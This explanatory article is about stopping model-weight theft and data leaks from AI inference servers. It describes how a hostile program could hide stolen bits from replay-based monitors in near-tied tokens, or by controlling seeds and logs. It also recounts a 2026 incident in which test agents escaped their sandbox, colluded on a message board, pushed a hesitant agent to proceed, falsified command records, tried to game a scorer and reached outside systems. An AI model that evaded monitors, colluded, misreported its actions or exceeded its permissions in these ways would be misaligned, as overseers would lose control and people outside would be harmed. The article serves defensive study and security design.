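A cap can't prevent distillation, because a rival who trains a model on the server's answers never needs the weights.

A rival that wants a million answers of 1,000 tokens each needs 2 GB of output at 2 bytes per token, which the example server produces in about three minutes. If the company capped total output at 10 GB a day, the rival would need at least five hours, and longer if other customers were using the server. The cap would delay those customers too. Compressing the traffic removes even this delay, since the outer machine restores the full text before the rival receives it. Limits on each account would slow the rival more directly, but the rival could get around them by opening more accounts.

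The loss is usually smaller than with stolen weights. Brown and colleagues note that models distilled in this way typically perform much worse than the original. They also cite a 2024 study in which researchers recovered a model's exact final layer using only ordinary customer access, so attackers can sometimes extract weights as well as skills from permitted answers.

The SL5 network that Thiergart and colleagues describe has no outside customers who could collect answers for distillation. A company that sells access to its model can withhold the model's reasoning, which saves bandwidth and gives rivals less to learn from. But it still has to send answers to its customers, including any rival with a paid account.

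## Monitoring what crosses the boundary

An upload cap limits how much data leaves an inference server, but small secrets fit easily under it. To catch those, someone has to examine the server's answers for stolen data. How much they can find depends on what they have access to besides the text.

### Why filters miss hidden data

The simplest filter searches for suspicious patterns, such as long runs of digits. It would catch the hostile program on the example server if the program pasted raw weights into an answer. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) points out that a thief can easily get past this filter, for example by replacing numbers with words.

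A *perplexity filter* measures how surprising a text is to a language model. If the model gives each token a probability *p*, then

perplexity = 2^(average of log₂(1/*p*))

If a model assigns each token in a text a probability of 50%, the text has a perplexity of 2. A long string of random tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has a perplexity of 100,000 or more, so the filter would flag it.

A careful attacker hides stolen data only where the model has several likely ways to continue. Suppose the model gives "large" and "big" a 50% chance each. The attacker's program writes "large" to send a 0 and "big" to send a 1. Both words add the same amount to the perplexity, and the sentence reads normally either way. If the program encrypts the data first, the bits look random, so each word appears half the time, as it would if no data were being stolen.

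### What a monitor can learn from the text alone

In 1998 Christian Cachin gave a precise definition of well-hidden data. Let C(*x*) be the probability that an ordinary message is *x*, and S(*x*) the probability that a message with hidden data is *x*. The difference between the two is

D = Σ C(*x*) log₂(C(*x*) / S(*x*))

where the sum covers every possible message. D is zero only if hidden data leaves the probability of every message unchanged. The hiding method is then *perfectly secure*, and no person or computer can do better than guessing, however long they study the text.

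The trick with "large" and "big" is perfectly secure because the model is equally likely to write either word. If the model would normally choose "large" 75% of the time, a program that still wrote each word half the time would use "big" too often. After 50 such choices, a monitor with the correct probabilities would typically have evidence of theft stronger than 1,000 to 1.

The program can avoid this with a *coupling*, which assigns secret bits to words while preserving the words' normal frequencies. It takes the next two secret bits and writes "big" if they are 11 and "large" otherwise. Two random bits are 11 a quarter of the time, which matches the normal frequency of "big". An accomplice who sees "big" learns both bits, and one who sees "large" can rule out 11. Each choice carries 0.81 bits on average.

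In *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling* (2022), Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues proved that every perfectly secure method amounts to a coupling. They also built a method that works for any kind of text whose probabilities the sender knows. In tests with GPT-2, an early language model, the measured difference from ordinary text was about as small as the computer's rounding errors. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026) reports that the method makes some decoding errors and is too slow to be practical with a full vocabulary. A thief could correct the errors with redundant data, but slow answers might attract attention.

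A program on an inference server has access to the exact probability of every token, because the model calculates it. Most people who want to hide a message in ordinary writing don't have this information.

Cachin's result covers monitors with unlimited computing power. In 2002, Nicholas Hopper, John Langford and Luis von Ahn studied monitors with realistic limits on computing power. As Rinberg and colleagues restate the 2002 theorem, if basic cryptography works, then for any efficient monitor there is a way to hide data in text so that the monitor flags the text hardly more often than innocent text. The method may take a great deal of computation, so the theorem doesn't prove that every thief can use it. But it means nobody can build a filter that reliably catches all hidden data from the text alone.

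According to the theory, stolen data hidden in a text also can't contain more information than there is randomness in that text. If the model could have written only one answer, the program can't hide any data in it.

### Replaying an answer

A language model's randomness comes from a generator that turns a starting number, the *seed*, into a series of random-looking numbers. The same seed always gives the same series, so a trusted machine can recompute an answer from the recorded prompt and seed and compare it with the one the server returned. This check is called *inference verification*.

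Many servers choose each token by a method known as Gumbel-max sampling. The model gives every token *i* a score ℓᵢ, and the seed supplies a random number gᵢ for it. The server picks the token with the highest value of

ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ

where T is the temperature, a setting that controls how varied the answers are. Suppose "large" and "big" both score 2.0, T is 1, and the seed gives them 0.3 and 1.1. Their totals are 2.3 and 3.1, so an honest server has to write "big". If the hostile program needs "large" to send a 0, it has to write a token that is 0.8 behind the right one.

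Rinberg and colleagues propose the following procedure:

1. A gateway outside the inference server records every prompt, answer and seed, along with the version of the model.
2. A trusted verification server picks some of these records at random.
3. It runs the prompt and the recorded answer through its own copy of the model, and uses the seed to work out which token belonged at each position.
4. It scores the differences and refers serious ones to the security team.

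Checking an answer takes less work than writing it. A model writes one token at a time, but it can process all the tokens of an existing text together, typically at three to five times the speed. The verification server also compares each token with what the model would have written after the recorded text before it, so one difference doesn't affect the rest of the comparison.

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) develops the same kind of check so that customers can tell whether a provider is running the model it advertised. It scores each token by the gap between that token's total and the right token's total, up to a maximum. With 300 tokens, the check could almost perfectly detect a provider that had rounded the model's weights to 4 bits to save money. It also finds ordinary bugs, which gives companies another reason to pay for it. A fault in Anthropic's service once stopped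 it from choosing the most likely tokens, and nobody found the fault for weeks.

Two alternatives seem less suitable for catching thieves. In the first, the server sends a compact fingerprint of the model's internal calculations. Karvonen and colleagues used this fingerprint to detect the rounding after only two tokens. But it proves only that the model processed the text, not that the model wrote it, so a thief could compute a valid fingerprint for an altered answer. The second, a *zero-knowledge proof*, would show mathematically that the server had done the whole calculation correctly, without anyone repeating it, but in one such system the proof for a 2,000-token answer would take about 41 days.

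### Numerical noise

Replays rarely match exactly. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so (*a* + *b*) + *c* can differ slightly from *a* + (*b* + *c*). A busy server groups requests differently from moment to moment, which changes the order of its additions. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which 1,000 runs of the same prompt produced 80 different answers, even though the sampling was not random.

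With a shared seed, more than 98% of tokens still match. Where they don't, usually only two or three candidates have nearly equal totals. Engineers can remove much of this noise by keeping the hardware and the order of the calculations the same, and could then require an exact match. This is difficult for large services, which often mix several kinds of chips and software.

The verification server therefore has to accept near-tied tokens, and a thief can hide data in the choice between them. Rinberg and colleagues calculate that a position where the server would accept *k* different tokens can carry at most log₂ *k* bits. If the server would accept only one token at 98% of positions and two at the rest, the thief could leak at most 0.02 bits per token on average, compared with about 16 if they could choose any token.

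### How many answers to check

A provider doesn't have to replay everything to catch a thief who alters many answers. If a fraction *p* of answers contain hidden data, the number of random checks *n* needed to pick at least one of them with probability *c* is

*n* ≥ ln(1 − *c*) / ln(1 − *p*)

If 1% of answers are altered, checking about 460 at random gives a 99% chance of picking at least one altered answer, whether the server sends a million answers a day or a billion. One altered answer may not be enough evidence, because honest answers contain differences too. A 99% chance of picking at least 100 altered answers requires 12,460 checks.

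The thief must not be able to predict which answers the verifier will pick, or they will hide data in the others. Sampling also works badly against a small theft. If the thief needs only one answer to send a secret, the provider has to replay 99% of all answers for a 99% chance of checking the right one. Replaying all the answers would take a fifth to a third as much computing as generating them did, and more if the prompts are long.

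### Three speeds of theft

Rinberg and colleagues distinguish thefts by how much time the defenders have:

- A **fast** theft finishes before anyone can respond. If 10,000 servers each send a different ten-thousandth of the weights, each has to send only 100 MB. At the example server's normal rate, that takes about 9 seconds.
- An **intermediate** theft takes days or weeks, so a security team has time to investigate and stop it.
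- A **slow** theft takes months or years, by which time the model may no longer be worth stealing.

Replaying answers afterwards would reveal a fast theft but not prevent it. To prevent it, the provider would need to cap total uploads, or hold each answer until it passed the check, which would make customers wait. Verification is more useful for slowing down thefts of intermediate speed. A thief who takes a lot of data each day produces many large deviations and is likely to get caught, so avoiding detection requires staying within the numerical noise and taking data more slowly.

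### From one day to more than 200

To measure how patient a thief would have to be, Rinberg and colleagues tested four open models with 3 to 30 billion weights on 500 prompts from real chats. With the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, hidden data was limited to less than 0.5% of what the server sent. For a server like the example, with a 1 TB model and 1,000 GB of traffic a day, that limit would raise the minimum time needed to steal the model from one day to more than 200.

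That comparison overstates the method's benefit, because only a thief who replaced every answer with raw data could finish in a day, and a simple filter would detect that. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, real chats compressed to 9% of their size, so perfectly hidden data could take up at most about 9% of similar text. A careful thief would therefore need at least 11 days even without verification, so verification probably slows the theft by closer to 20-fold than 200-fold. The thief could also compress the weights first. If the example server's model shrank to 72 GB, as the method of Brown and colleagues might allow, the thief could export it in about two weeks despite verification.

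The slowdown also depends on customers' prompts. Kezins (2026), in *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification*, measured slowdowns of roughly 150 to 250 times with ordinary prompts on six models, but only 60 to 118 times when the attacker chose the prompts.

Rinberg and colleagues report the false alarm rate inconsistently. It is below 10⁻² (1% of tokens) in their abstract but 10⁻²% (0.01%) in their list of contributions. Nearly every honest answer of 500 tokens would contain a false alarm at the higher rate, compared with about one in twenty at the lower rate. Their charts show the rate in percent, so the lower figure is probably correct.

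### What a replay can't show

Verification can confirm that the server ran the model correctly, but the model's answer may still be unsafe to send. Rinberg and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks in which a model reveals its own weights as "intended behavior". Verification also misses leaks of other secrets. If a planted instruction causes the client's agent to put the merger terms in a message, the verification server will replay the same prompt, get the same message and approve it. It would also approve a message in which the model had hidden something without being instructed to. Only limits on what the agent can read and where it can send data help against these leaks.

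The method also depends on keeping the hostile program from controlling the seeds or the log. If the program can choose its own seeds, it can try many and send whichever answer encodes the right bits, and every token will pass the check. If it controls the log, it can record the answer the model should have given and send a different one. Rinberg and colleagues suggest storing hashes of the records in several independent places, so that an attacker can't change them later without being detected. They also assume that the attacker can't use side channels such as the timing of answers.

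The verification server needs its own copy of the weights, which gives thieves another target. But it doesn't have to serve customers, so its owner can keep it almost completely disconnected and let out only its verdicts.

Speculative decoding can also make monitoring harder. Some versions accept any sufficiently likely token that a smaller model suggests, so more than one token can be correct, and a thief can hide more data in the choice of tokens.

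### Adding up weak evidence

An attacker who leaks data slowly may never produce a token that looks suspicious by itself. A follow-up from October, *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026), combines evidence from many answers. Between 41% and 87% of honest answers in the tests had at least one token that differed on replay, so counting the answers with mismatches doesn't help much. But honest mismatches mostly occur where the top two tokens are nearly tied. In the closest ties, 10% to 40% of tokens differed, compared with less than 0.1% where the gap was widest.

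The monitor therefore records whether each answer contains a mismatch at a wide gap. It works like a gambler betting that such answers are more common than they should be. It starts with 1 unit of evidence and multiplies it after every answer by

1 + λ(A − *q*)

Here A is 1 if the answer contains such a mismatch and 0 otherwise. *q* is the mismatch rate expected from honest traffic, and λ is the size of the bet, which the monitor sets using only earlier answers.

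Suppose *q* is 10% and the monitor makes the largest bet the researchers allow, λ = 5. An answer with a wide mismatch multiplies the evidence by 5.5, and any other answer halves it. With honest traffic the average multiplier is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the evidence does not grow on average. If a thief causes wide mismatches in half the answers, the evidence typically grows by about two thirds per answer and passes 200 after about 11 answers. The real monitor averages seven of these bets, each with a different definition of a wide mismatch.

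An alarm sounds at 200. A gambler who starts with 1 unit in a fair game and can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 200 (0.5%) chance of ever reaching 200. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues allow another 0.5% for the risk that they set *q* too low, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%.

This guarantee requires the provider to measure *q* during a period when it knows the server is clean. It also requires customers to keep sending the same mix of prompts to the same model on the same hardware and software. In a commercial service, all of these change often, so the provider would have to keep remeasuring *q*. The thief could wait for one of those periods, or send unusual prompts.

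Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested the monitor on four models with two kinds of thief. The first can't see the seed and so doesn't know which token the verifier expects. The monitor caught this thief in all 1,000 simulated runs on each model, after a median of 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms on honest traffic. That is fast enough to protect the weights but may be too slow to protect a key. Judging by the leak rates and the usual length of the answers, the thief could have sent roughly 130 to 740 bits by then, enough for a 256-bit key on three of the four models.

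The second kind of thief knows the seed and changes tokens only in near-ties. The table shows how often the monitor caught this thief within 250 answers at three leak rates.

| Model | Slowest leak | Middle | Fastest leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.007 bits per token: 0% | 0.018: 46% | 0.036: 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.010: 6% | 0.026: 100% | 0.047: 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.010: 0% | 0.024: 0% | 0.046: 2% |
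| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.007: 0% | 0.017: 0% | 0.030: 0% |

The last two models use only some of their weights for each token, and their honest answers contained about three to four times as many mismatches per token as those of the other two, which makes theft harder to detect. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues warn that four models are too few to show that this design causes the difference.

At 0.03 bits per token, sending the example server's 1 TB of weights takes about 2.7 × 10¹⁴ tokens. If a token takes 2 bytes, that is more than 500 days of the server's entire output. A 256-bit key takes only about 8,500 tokens. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the monitor never caught the thief in 250 answers, which were enough to send about eight keys.

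A larger test might have produced better results. The researchers used only 125 answers per model to measure honest behaviour, so they had to set *q* cautiously high. A provider with millions of clean answers could set it much closer to the true rate. Hiding the seed from the inference program would help even more. A separate trusted component could hold the seed and choose the tokens, so the inference program could not determine which near-ties were safe to use.

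The accomplice also has to decode the message, which in these tests required the probabilities of the most likely tokens. Some services return these probabilities with each answer. Anthropic's main interface doesn't, and Google is withdrawing the option for its Gemini 3 models. Withholding the probabilities blocks the tested method, but a thief could switch to a slower code that needs only the text.

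The follow-up also tested the earlier scoring rule, under which a token is "dangerous" if it doesn't fit the seed and is also far down the model's own ranking. An alarm at the first dangerous token went off in at least 98% of honest runs but never caught the thief who couldn't see the seed, because that thief always chose tokens near the top of the ranking, while honest sampling occasionally picks one from further down. The comparison is a little unfair, because Rinberg and colleagues had left open how to combine scores and never recommended sounding the alarm at the first dangerous token. The result does help settle their false-alarm rate, for which there are two published figures. On Llama-3.2-3B, it implies that about four of 250 honest answers contained a dangerous token, or around 0.008% of all the tokens, which is close to the lower figure.

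### Sealing the system and seeing inside it

The verification server must read an answer to replay it, but the rest of the boundary exists to stop people from reading answers. If an enclave encrypts each answer for the client, a gateway outside the enclave can log only ciphertext. The provider could rely on the enclave's own log instead, but a hostile program inside the enclave can write anything to that log.

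Companies have run into this conflict even without enclaves. Many use endpoint detection software, which monitors the programs on each computer for signs of an attack. Corporate security teams evaluating Claude Cowork asked why this software couldn't monitor activity inside it. The virtual machine that contains the agent also keeps the security software out, so the software can detect only what Anthropic calls "an opaque hypervisor process".

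Anthropic currently lets administrators download event logs afterwards, but admits that this is not live monitoring. If a planted instruction makes an agent send data out, the log shows only an authorised request that succeeded. Anthropic therefore prefers to inspect what a tool returns before the model reads it, which a small, fast model can do. This inspection adds some delay and doesn't catch everything.

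Without looking inside the boundary, the host can count how much data leaves and where it goes, and the log of the key management service (KMS) can reveal an unusual request for the weights' key. But a hostile program that has passed attestation requests the key at start-up, like any other program, and the KMS doesn't record what the program does next.

### Monitors inside the enclave

Gloria Z (2026) argues in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, written for a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that designers can put the monitor inside the sealed area. Safety filters, access controls and audit logs would run there alongside the model. Attestation would show everyone which monitoring code was running, but the operator still couldn't read the conversations.

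On the example server, the monitor could have its own enclave between the inference program and the network. The inference program would pass each answer unencrypted to the monitor, which would log it, check it and encrypt it for the client. If the two programs shared an enclave, an attacker who took over the inference program might be able to switch off the monitor. The KMS would release the key to the weights only if both enclaves were running approved code, so an operator who removed the monitor would be unable to use the model.

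The attested hash has to cover everything that affects the monitor. If it omits a configuration file or start-up option that can turn the monitor off, the attestation will still look correct when the monitor is off. Gloria Z notes that the security company Trail of Bits stressed this kind of gap in its audit of WhatsApp's private AI system.

An operator could also start a second virtual machine with no monitor, and the first one's attestation wouldn't reveal it. Gloria Z calls this "the gaping hole in this plan", because she wants governments to be able to verify everything a data centre does. If 1% of a 10,000-GPU data centre escaped monitoring, those 100 GPUs could do about 10²⁴ operations in about 100 days, enough to reach a threshold in one proposed treaty. The problem is smaller for a company that only wants to protect its weights, because its KMS wouldn't release the key to the second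 machine.

Everyone who relies on such a monitor also has to trust the chip's manufacturer. Whoever controls the keys that certify the chips could produce a valid attestation for a monitor that isn't running.

### The objection from privacy

Strict monitoring of AI systems could easily become mass surveillance. A company that can search every answer for stolen weights could also search every conversation for political opinions, and a government could order it to do so. Gloria Z considers losing privacy in the name of AI safety one of the worst ways AI governance could fail.

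She replies that the rules can govern how the system handles data without anyone collecting it. To check that every request passes through the approved filters, an auditor would need the attestation and the source code but no conversations. A second private AI system could decide what to do about flagged messages, under its own published rules. An enclave might even make a service easier to audit, because outsiders could verify what the monitor does instead of relying on the company's word.

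This works only if outsiders can read the monitor's code and somebody actually does. A company may not want to publish its filters, since attackers would study them too. Attestation would show users that the monitor had changed, but it wouldn't stop a government from requiring the change.

Checking for stolen weights is less intrusive than most monitoring because it doesn't require judging what people write. The verification server can compare the tokens inside its own enclave, report a score and delete the text. Rinberg and colleagues also suggest counting each customer's suspicious tokens under a pseudonym computed with a secret key that changes regularly. The provider would look more closely only at customers whose count passed a set limit. Whoever holds the key could still identify the customers, so an enclave should hold it.

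An alarm is useful only if somebody investigates it, and an automatic score may not be enough for that. Rinberg and colleagues recommend first slowing down the affected accounts or servers, then isolating machines that keep producing suspicious answers, and in some cases contacting the customers. This gives an innocent customer a chance to explain, but it may also mean that an investigator reads the client's merger terms when only a rounding error triggered the alarm.

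## Which attacks the combined layers stop

No single defence described so far stops every theft, so a designer has to combine them and work out what still gets through.

### A request through the whole system

The reference design below handles the lawyer's request to review the merger terms in light of recent case law. It is hypothetical, but companies already use many of its parts.

| Compartment | What it holds | Where it can send data |
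|---|---|---|
| Browsing compartment | A research question and a small model | One legal database, through a terminating proxy, and the reading compartment, over a one-way link |
| Reading compartment (enclave) | The client's file and the search results | The inference server |
| Inference server (enclave) | The weights and the current prompt | The exit monitor |
| Exit monitor (enclave) | Finished answers and random seeds | The client and the verification server |
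| Verification server | A second copy of the weights | The security team, which gets only verdicts |
| Key management service (KMS) | The key that unwraps the weights' key | The inference server and the verification server, after attestation |

The request takes seven steps:

1. At start-up, the inference server and the exit monitor prove to the KMS which code they are running. Only then does the KMS release the weights' key.
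2. The lawyer's computer checks the enclaves' attestations and encrypts the merger terms for the reading compartment. She writes a separate research question that doesn't mention the deal, because the database's owner will see the searches.
3. The small model in the browsing compartment runs the searches, and the results cross the one-way link.
4. The reading compartment labels everything as readable only by the lawyer, then sends it to the inference server.
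5. The large model scores the possible next tokens. The exit monitor picks each one using a seed that the inference program never sees.
6. The monitor checks the label, records the review for a possible replay and encrypts it for the lawyer. It sends packets of one size at a fixed rate.
7. A hardware upload cap counts the data leaving the building.

If one of the court rulings contains a planted instruction to send the file to a rival, the model can't carry it out because its output goes only to the lawyer. The instruction can still spoil the review. The server's operator sees a steady stream of packets that look identical.

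### Five premises

The argument that this design is safe depends on five claims:

1. Every exit passes through a control at the boundary.
2. The hardware and code are what the attestation says they are.
3. Keys go only to that code.
4. Permitted output carries too little to matter.
5. The layers fail independently.

The first four would be enough if they were certain. The fifth matters because none of them is.

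A designer can control only the exits they know about. A service meant to bring data in, such as a software cache, can also carry data out, and so can a maintenance login. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that even a correct list of permitted services can become too permissive as engineers update the program it was written for. The best defense is to start with no connections and make somebody justify each one. This works well for the inference server, which needs very few connections, but less well for the browsing compartment, because the designer has to understand everything the legal database lets a visitor do.

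Researchers have already forged attestations, both with cheap hardware in a memory slot and with software alone. Even a genuine attestation can describe a program with an undiscovered bug. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group that Pattern Labs and Anthropic quote, aims only to keep attacks from being "economically or logically viable". Guards and certificates for particular machines make attacks harder for an outsider, but do little against a cloud provider that employs the guards.

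Even if attestation works, an insider who can edit the KMS policy can send the key elsewhere. Anthropic's *Frontier model security* recommends that nobody have permanent access to critical systems. An employee would have to ask a coworker for temporary access and give a business reason, a practice major technology companies already use. A thief with one stolen login would then fail. But a coworker who approves requests all day may stop reading them, as users of Claude Code did with its permission requests.

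The claim about output is false for small secrets, since a 256-bit key fits in one message. It is doubtful even for the weights on a busy commercial server, where a thief who compressed them might need only about two weeks to extract them despite replayed answers. The argument can still hold if the claim covers only weights behind a strict cap. For small secrets, the designer needs to claim instead that no compartment that can write to outsiders ever holds the secret. The browsing compartment meets this condition because it never receives the merger file.

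The inference server could leak the weights' key, because it needs the key at start-up and later writes to customers. A leaked key is useless without an encrypted copy of the weights, so the designer should guard those copies too. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also advise against protecting too many copies with the same KMS key, to limit what one leaked key can decrypt.

### What independence is worth

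If each of four layers misses 10% of attacks and the misses are independent, the chance that an attack gets past all four is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000.

Now suppose all four rely on one component, such as a login system, that fails 2% of the time and disables every layer when it does. The chance becomes

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0201

which is about 200 times higher. Improving the layers hardly helps, because the shared component sets a floor of 2%.

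| Design | Attacks that get through |
|---|---|
| Four independent layers, each missing 10% | 1 in 10,000 |
| The same layers, all relying on a component that fails 2% of the time | 201 in 10,000 |
| Better layers, each missing 1%, all relying on that component | 200 in 10,000 |
| Layers missing 10%, only two of which rely on that component | 3 in 10,000 |

Moving two layers off the shared component does far more good than making all four of them ten times better.

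Layers can also fail together even if they share no parts, because a skilled attacker is more likely to beat all of them. Suppose one attack in ten comes from an expert, and each layer misses 55% of expert attacks and 5% of the rest. Each layer still misses 10% of attacks overall, but about 92 in 10,000 get past all four.

A low failure rate is also less reassuring if the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one of 10,000 independent attempts succeeds is 63%. Software can make that many attempts quickly, and once one works, the attacker can reuse it.

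The layers of the reference design share some components. If its three enclaves use chips from one manufacturer, a single flaw could expose all of them, so the exit monitor should run on another manufacturer's hardware. The same engineers may also build every program, and the same administrators may run every machine. The upload cap is probably the most independent layer, since it can be a simple device that shares no software with the rest.

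### Ten attacks

In the next table, "stopped" means a layer prevents the theft by itself if it works as designed. "Slowed" means the layer makes the theft slower, more difficult, or easier to notice. The key column includes attestation and the KMS policy, and the monitoring column includes the upload cap.

| Attack | Encryption and enclaves | Keys | Partitioning | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
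| Stolen disks | Stopped | Stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped |
| Curious operator, using software | Stopped | Stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped |
| Physical tampering | Slowed | Not stopped | Not stopped | Slowed |
| Compromised inference software | Not stopped | Not stopped | Slowed | Slowed |
| Hijacked agent | Not stopped | Not stopped | Stopped | Slowed |
| AI that seeks an exit | Not stopped | Not stopped | Slowed | Slowed |
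| Corrupted build | Not stopped | Slowed | Slowed | Slowed |
| Insider with policy rights | Not stopped | Slowed | Slowed | Slowed |
| Small secret hidden in text | Not stopped | Not stopped | Slowed | Slowed |
| Persuasion of the human recipient | Not stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped |

Encryption and key control do little against programs and people with legitimate access. Defense against most of the attacks in the table therefore depends on partitioning and monitoring, which usually slow an attack without stopping it.

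Some of the marks overstate the protection. A stolen disk stays unreadable only while its encryption holds and nobody leaks the key. The operator's attack fails only if the hardware has no known flaws that software can exploit. Reproducible builds can miss a corrupted compiler, and monitoring barely slows the leak of a small secret, because the secret fits in so few answers.

Partitioning stops a hijacked agent only if both its connections and its permissions are narrow. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) gives the example of a gym's agent whose permissions limited which service it could call but not whose reservations it could change.

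No layer stops the AI from persuading the lawyer, because the system exists to deliver its answer to her. Agents have already tried to manipulate people. ReversingLabs reports that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 cases of agents taking "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations" during cyber tests. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) reports that in some of that activity, agents invented human identities to deceive people. The best defence is probably a check outside the boundary, such as requiring a second person who hasn't read the answer to approve any drastic step it recommends.

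### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents got out of OpenAI's test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report calls it the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation. The agents ran mainly on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, but also on GPT-5.6 Sol.

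OpenAI was using ExploitGym to test how well its models could exploit software flaws. In this test, an agent has to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. Each agent worked in its own container without direct internet access, but many needed to install software. OpenAI therefore gave every agent access to Artifactory, a service that fetches software packages from the internet and keeps copies. Artifactory was the permitted exit, and many agents used the same login for it.

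The trouble started during training, two months before the break-in. On 12 May, an agent that lacked a file it needed left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and started replying. Their shared login allowed them to write files, so they could do this without exploiting a flaw. By late May, they had also found a flaw that made Artifactory pass requests to the wider internet.

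| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet through Artifactory | At about this time, an internal team saw the message board in use and forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Became administrators of Artifactory and scanned the internal network | An alert led responders to the message board, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
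| 4–7 July | Overloaded Artifactory until it failed | Found the unauthorised administrator, removed the shared login, rebuilt the service and resumed testing |
| 8–13 July | Got out again, set up a new message board and broke into Hugging Face | Did not detect this until later |
| 19–20 July | Took control of an internal research cluster | Investigated an alert about unusual account activity and connected it to Hugging Face the next day |

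Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. On 17 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI's monitoring produced warnings, and the responders in June correctly identified the message board and the route through Artifactory. But OpenAI says the leaders handling the July outage didn't know about the message board or understand its importance. They repaired the flaw that had made the agents administrators, and the agents found another way out less than 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online.

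### What the agents were trying to do

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the July message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, sent two staff to OpenAI for six days. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who had proposed upload caps in 2024, went with them.

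Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible by mistake. According to OpenAI, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. The agents had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks, but they expected the scoring program to check how they got the flags. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include that check, so the agents could have submitted the flags they already had. OpenAI's technical report describes the attack as a search for solutions online, while METR thinks the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked.

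The agents also influenced one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes one agent that paused because running code on Hugging Face's servers seemed unauthorised, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A few agents refused to take part, but more than 90% of the 533 that METR counted as active on the board beforehand joined the attack.

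METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it examined, in which an agent falsified the record of a command. These were small tests, and the preparations were visible in the transcripts. OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately see. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless the monitors used a different record from the one METR received. Either way, a monitor should collect its evidence somewhere the agent can't write to.

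METR's independence had limits. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says any removals important to the conclusions are noted in it. METR also relied on AI agents that were often unreliable to read the transcripts. It didn't assess OpenAI's safeguards or repairs, so the claims about those come from OpenAI.

### Which layers were shared

In the test environment, containers were meant to separate the agents, network controls to block the internet, logins to restrict access and monitoring to detect intruders. Artifactory undermined most of these layers. Horatau (2026) points out in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* that Artifactory let separate containers communicate and treated agents with the same login as a single user.

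On 9 July, an agent took control of the virtual machine around its container and tried to reach the internet directly. OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection, so the agent went through Artifactory instead. The network block worked as designed, but it depended on a service that the agents could take over.

The monitoring wasn't fully separate either. On 19 July, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. The clean-up had also left material from earlier attacks in a part of Artifactory that anyone in the environment could read. Agents running a different model found it and used it to get administrator access again.

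In the arithmetic above, the shared component fails 2% of the time. But Artifactory was exposed to hundreds of agents for weeks and failed repeatedly, so the quality of the layers that relied on it hardly mattered.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI removed Artifactory from the environment and required the agents' containers to run inside small virtual machines. For high-risk work, it now has separate network controls at the sandbox and the surrounding cluster, and tries to prevent a compromised program from changing either. High-risk agents can get web content only from a cache. OpenAI also moved the research model's weights to restricted storage and began changing the keys that protect them.

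OpenAI also changed its monitoring. It already had programs that read a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning the model writes while working, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It now requires them whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or testing. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be optimistic, because it had improved its monitoring with hindsight from this incident.

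An earlier alert might not have been enough, since staff received one in June and let the test continue. Under a new rule for the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This may be the most valuable change, because in July the agents went from running code on one part of Hugging Face's system to controlling several clusters in under 13 hours.

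OpenAI concludes in its technical report that "no single control should ever be assumed to be fully robust", and calls for several independent controls for each security goal. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August.

### A failure of sandboxes or of ordinary security

Horatau considers the incident a major security failure with little to do with AI. Browser designers have long assumed that attackers will eventually break a sandbox, so they add defences behind it. OpenAI put models trained to find software flaws in an environment where every agent could reach the same internet-connected service. In *AI safety vs security*, Alderson also suspects that the escapes reflect how AI companies think about security.

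Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, is just as critical of OpenAI's response. He notes that the company rebuilt Artifactory without fixing a publicly known flaw in its operating system. He also doubts that better sandboxes will solve the problem. In September, after announcing its new controls, OpenAI paused training of its latest internal model because an agent had used the domain name system, which looks up internet addresses, to contact an outside chatbot.

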